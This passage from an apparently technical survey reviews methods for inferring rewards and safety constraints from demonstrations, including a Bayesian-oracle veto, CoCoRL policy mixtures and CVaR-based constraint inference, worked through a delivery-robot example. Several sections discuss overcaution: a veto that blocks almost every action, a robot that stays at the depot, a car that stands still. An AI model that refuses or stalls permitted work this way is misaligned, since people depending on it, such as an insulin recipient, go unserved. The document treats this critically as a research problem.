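When the remaining explanations are all reward functions, the observer can average over them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. The first group picks any reward that fits and uses it as if it were correct, which often fails in a new environment. The second minimizes the worst shortfall over all the rewards that fit, which can be too conservative and hard to compute. The third, which Lazzati and Metelli favor, minimizes the average shortfall.

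Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, minimizing the average shortfall gives the same policy as planning with the average reward. The weights are difficult to choose. A common choice is to treat all rewards between $-1$ and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They propose weights that avoid this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average.

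The set of rewards that fit is unbounded, so the observer also has to choose an upper limit. The courier's refusals are consistent with any penalty of 80 or more. If the observer averages penalties from 80 to 200, the result is 140, and the robot accepts 8 units for a 5% chance of harm. If the range extends to 1,000, the average is 540, and the robot declines the same offer. A hard prohibition has no finite penalty to include in the average, so the observer has to handle it separately.

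### Letting a cautious explanation veto

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a veto for AI systems that don't know which theory of the world is true. It assumes that one of the theories under consideration is true. A majority vote among the theories can go wrong if the true one is in the minority, but the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is never below the true probability.

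The method keeps only the plausible theories, because letting every conceivable theory rule out actions would block nearly everything. It ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total up to and including it. Suppose the observer gives A 60%, B 30%, C 8% and D 2%. C's 8% is about 0.08 of the running total of 98%. With $\alpha=0.05$, C stays and rules out the shortcut, while D drops out. With $\alpha=0.1$, C drops out too and the robot takes the shortcut.

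Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. This result suits tied explanations because it holds even when the theories predict the same data. Their stronger result for independent observations requires the data to eventually single out the true theory, which can't happen between two couriers that always behave alike. Both results assume that the true theory was a candidate to begin with.

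Bengio and colleagues tested the veto on a simulated gambling machine with ten actions. A reward above a set level made the machine explode and ended the episode, so the agent had a reason to take risks. With a small $\alpha$, the veto rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the veto rejected few actions, and the agent died often. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. They list overcaution first among the open problems.

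Overcaution is a serious objection to using a veto everywhere. If every route carries some risk, a robot under D's veto stays at the depot. This may be acceptable for a robot that delivers lunch, but a robot that delivers insulin can hurt someone by not arriving. The observer should therefore treat staying put as an option and compare its harms with those of the other options. A veto makes most sense when there is a safe alternative with only minor drawbacks, like the original detour.

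### Combining policies that were safe

An observer can sometimes avoid choosing an explanation by staying close to what demonstrators have already done. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that several demonstrators pursue different rewards but obey the same limits on expected cost. The observer knows that every demonstrated policy was safe, but doesn't know the rewards, the costs or the limits.

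Suppose a robot follows policy $\pi_1$ with probability $w$ and policy $\pi_2$ otherwise, and sticks with its choice for the whole task. Its expected cost is

$$J_c=w\,J_c(\pi_1)+(1-w)\,J_c(\pi_2)\le w\,d+(1-w)\,d=d.$$

The mixture meets the limit whatever $c$ and $d$ are. The same argument covers any number of policies and limits. It also covers any policy with the same average features as a mixture, as long as costs are weighted sums of those features. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, CoCoRL, finds all such policies and picks the one that earns the most under a new reward.

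For example, suppose one courier always takes the detour and another takes the shortcut, which has a 5% chance of harm, on 20% of trips. A robot offered 8 units for the shortcut can take it on up to 20% of trips, for an average gain of 1.6 units per trip. It can't safely take it on 21%, because the limit might be exactly a 1% chance of harm per trip. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside this set, some set of limits would fit the demonstrations and forbid that policy.

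They compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL on grids of 100 cells, with limits on how often the agent could visit ten of them. CoCoRL's policies were safe throughout, and their return approached the best safe return with more demonstrations. None of the IRL versions learned safe policies, not even the one given the demonstrators' true rewards. One reason is that a single penalty shared by all demonstrators may not exist. If a limit forces demonstrators to split their time equally between two actions, the penalties on those actions must be equal to explain a demonstrator who values both equally, but must differ by exactly 1 to explain one who values the second action 1 unit more.

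A simpler method stored the demonstrators' policies and reused the best one for each new reward. It matched CoCoRL on the original grids but became unsafe when the researchers removed the random moves from the environment.

In a driving simulator, the researchers provided demonstrations of left and right turns at an intersection, then asked for a policy that went straight. CoCoRL remained safe and achieved high returns with about 200 demonstrations. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances. When CoCoRL's optimizer found no policy it could certify, the car stood still before the intersection and received no reward.

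All of these demonstrators were designed with limits. If the courier is A, the guarantee can permit behavior that A would reject. Suppose A takes the shortcut for 8 units, and the observer records this as a safe policy. When the shortcut later offers 0.1 units, a robot that maximizes reward among safe policies will take it every time, but A would decline because A accepted the risk only for a large enough gain.

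### When the mixture breaks the limit

The guarantee also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the demonstrators keep the CVaR of their losses over the worst 10% of outcomes at or below 1. One policy always loses 1, so its CVaR is 1. Another loses 2 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. Half of its worst 10% of outcomes are losses of 2 and the other half are zero, so its CVaR is also 1.

A robot that flips a fair coin between them loses 2 with probability 0.025, 1 with probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Its worst tenth consists of 2.5 percentage points at a loss of 2 and 7.5 at a loss of 1, so its CVaR is

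$$\frac{0.025\times2+0.075\times1}{0.1}=1.25.$$

Both original policies are within the limit, but the mixture exceeds it. The worst tenth of the mixture's outcomes contains the bad outcomes of both policies and none of the second policy's harmless ones. Mixing doesn't cause this problem under a limit on expected cost, because expected cost counts every outcome.

| Kind of limit | Does a mixture of safe policies stay safe? |
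|---|---|
| Expected cost | Yes |
| Probability of harm, averaged over the whole policy | Yes |
| No chance of harm | Yes |
| Probability of harm on each trip (agent C) | Only if the robot keeps to routes that were safe |
| CVaR of the total loss | Not always |

The row for agent C depends on which features the observer records. If the demonstrators always used an alley with a 1% chance of harm, an observer who records only harms would also count it as safe to take a shortcut with a 5% chance of harm on one trip in five, although C forbids the shortcut. Recording the routes avoids this error. If a CVaR limit remains possible, the robot can copy one demonstrated policy without mixing it with others, as long as the environment hasn't changed.

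### Caution that comes from the method

Some methods account for uncertainty about constraints or dynamics when choosing a policy. This can make a robot safer, but the extra caution may come from a setting the designer chose.

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, account for random transitions by limiting the CVaR of the robot's total learned cost instead of the average. They account for limited data by generating extra trajectories and training the constraint on them as well. The table compares their method with the best result from four others on three grids where 1% of moves were random. The best violation rate and the best reward may come from different methods.

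| Grid | Violation rate, Xu and Liu | Violation rate, best other | Reward, Xu and Liu | Reward, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 33% | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 34% | 45% | 0.36 | 0.13 |

These are clear improvements, but a robot that breaks its constraint in a third of its runs is still far from safe. Xu and Liu also tested a robot that was given the true constraint. Limiting the CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes usually led to fewer violations than limiting the average, but sometimes made the robot too cautious to earn much reward. Because this robot had nothing to infer, all of the added risk aversion came from the designers' choice of measure.

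An observer who overlooks this choice can misjudge the limit on harm, or the penalty for it, by a factor of four. Suppose the demonstrator limits its average chance of harm to 1% and takes the 5% shortcut on 20% of trips. A robot that applies the same limit of 0.01 to CVaR over the worst quarter will take the shortcut on only 5% of trips, so its limit on the average chance of harm will appear to be 0.25%. If training continues until the robot matches the demonstrator's 20%, the learned penalty per harm has to fall to a quarter of its true value.

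In the confidence-aware method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, the user sets the level of caution by choosing a confidence level. For each trajectory, a network produces a distribution over how acceptable the trajectory is, for example the share of people who would call it safe. The method scores the trajectory by a low percentile of this distribution instead of the mean. If the density is proportional to $x^8$ between 0 and 1, the mean is 0.9, but the score is 0.87 at 70% confidence and 0.77 at 90%. More data narrows the distribution and brings these scores closer together.

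In a simulated walker with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With this method, the user can also find out when there are too few demonstrations to reach a desired reward at the chosen confidence, and then collect more or accept less confidence. The confidence level still depends on the assumption that the demonstrator has a constraint.

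Errors in the assumed dynamics call for a different kind of protection. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) models these errors as an opponent that tries to disrupt the robot, and trains a policy to stay safe against it. Here too, a wide safety margin may reflect the assumed strength of the opponent. Zhang and colleagues, who learn from safe data alone, object that the uncertainty-aware methods still need online data. For constraints of known form, they analyze how errors in the learned dynamics affect the recovered constraint, which can help a designer decide whether to add a margin.

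Risk aversion can also enter through the score used to compare methods. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* compares methods once by their average results and once with a penalty for variability. Its method had the best trade-off between reward and safety on one navigation task under both scores. On two other tasks it came second, at least when the score penalized variability. A company that selects a robot by the score with the penalty favors predictable behavior, whatever the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

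### What to record

Whoever deploys the robot should be able to see which parts of its behavior rest on evidence. For the courier, a short record would be enough:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Fixed penalty, CVaR, chance constraint on each trip, hard prohibition |
| Assumptions | The courier knows $g$ and $p$, makes no mistakes and has no ban on the street itself |
| Tested range | $g$ from 1 to 4, only at $p=0.05$ |
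| Ruled out | Penalties below 80 per harm, limits of 5% or more |
| Remaining tie | At $p=0.05$ and $g=8$, A and B take the shortcut and C and D do not |
| Default | Detour on 5% trips worth up to 8 units; ask a person about other risky trips |
| Reason for the default | Equal odds on a rule, with a net cost of 10 for breaking it |
| Caution added by the method | None |
| Evidence that would reopen the choice | A deliberate shortcut at any known risk, or a new judgment from residents about the cost |

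The entry for the tested range should list the combinations of $g$ and $p$ that the courier faced. Separate ranges, such as "rewards up to 8 and risks up to 5%", don't show which rewards came with which risks, and could describe a courier that saw 8 units only on an empty street. The record should also name the people who set the cost of breaking the rule, since a different cost could reverse the default.

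The company should keep the new robot's logs separate from the original courier's. The new robot takes the detour at 8 units because the company chose that default. If someone later adds those trips to the demonstrations, they will look like evidence that the courier refused 8 units, and an observer could rule out A based on choices the courier never made.
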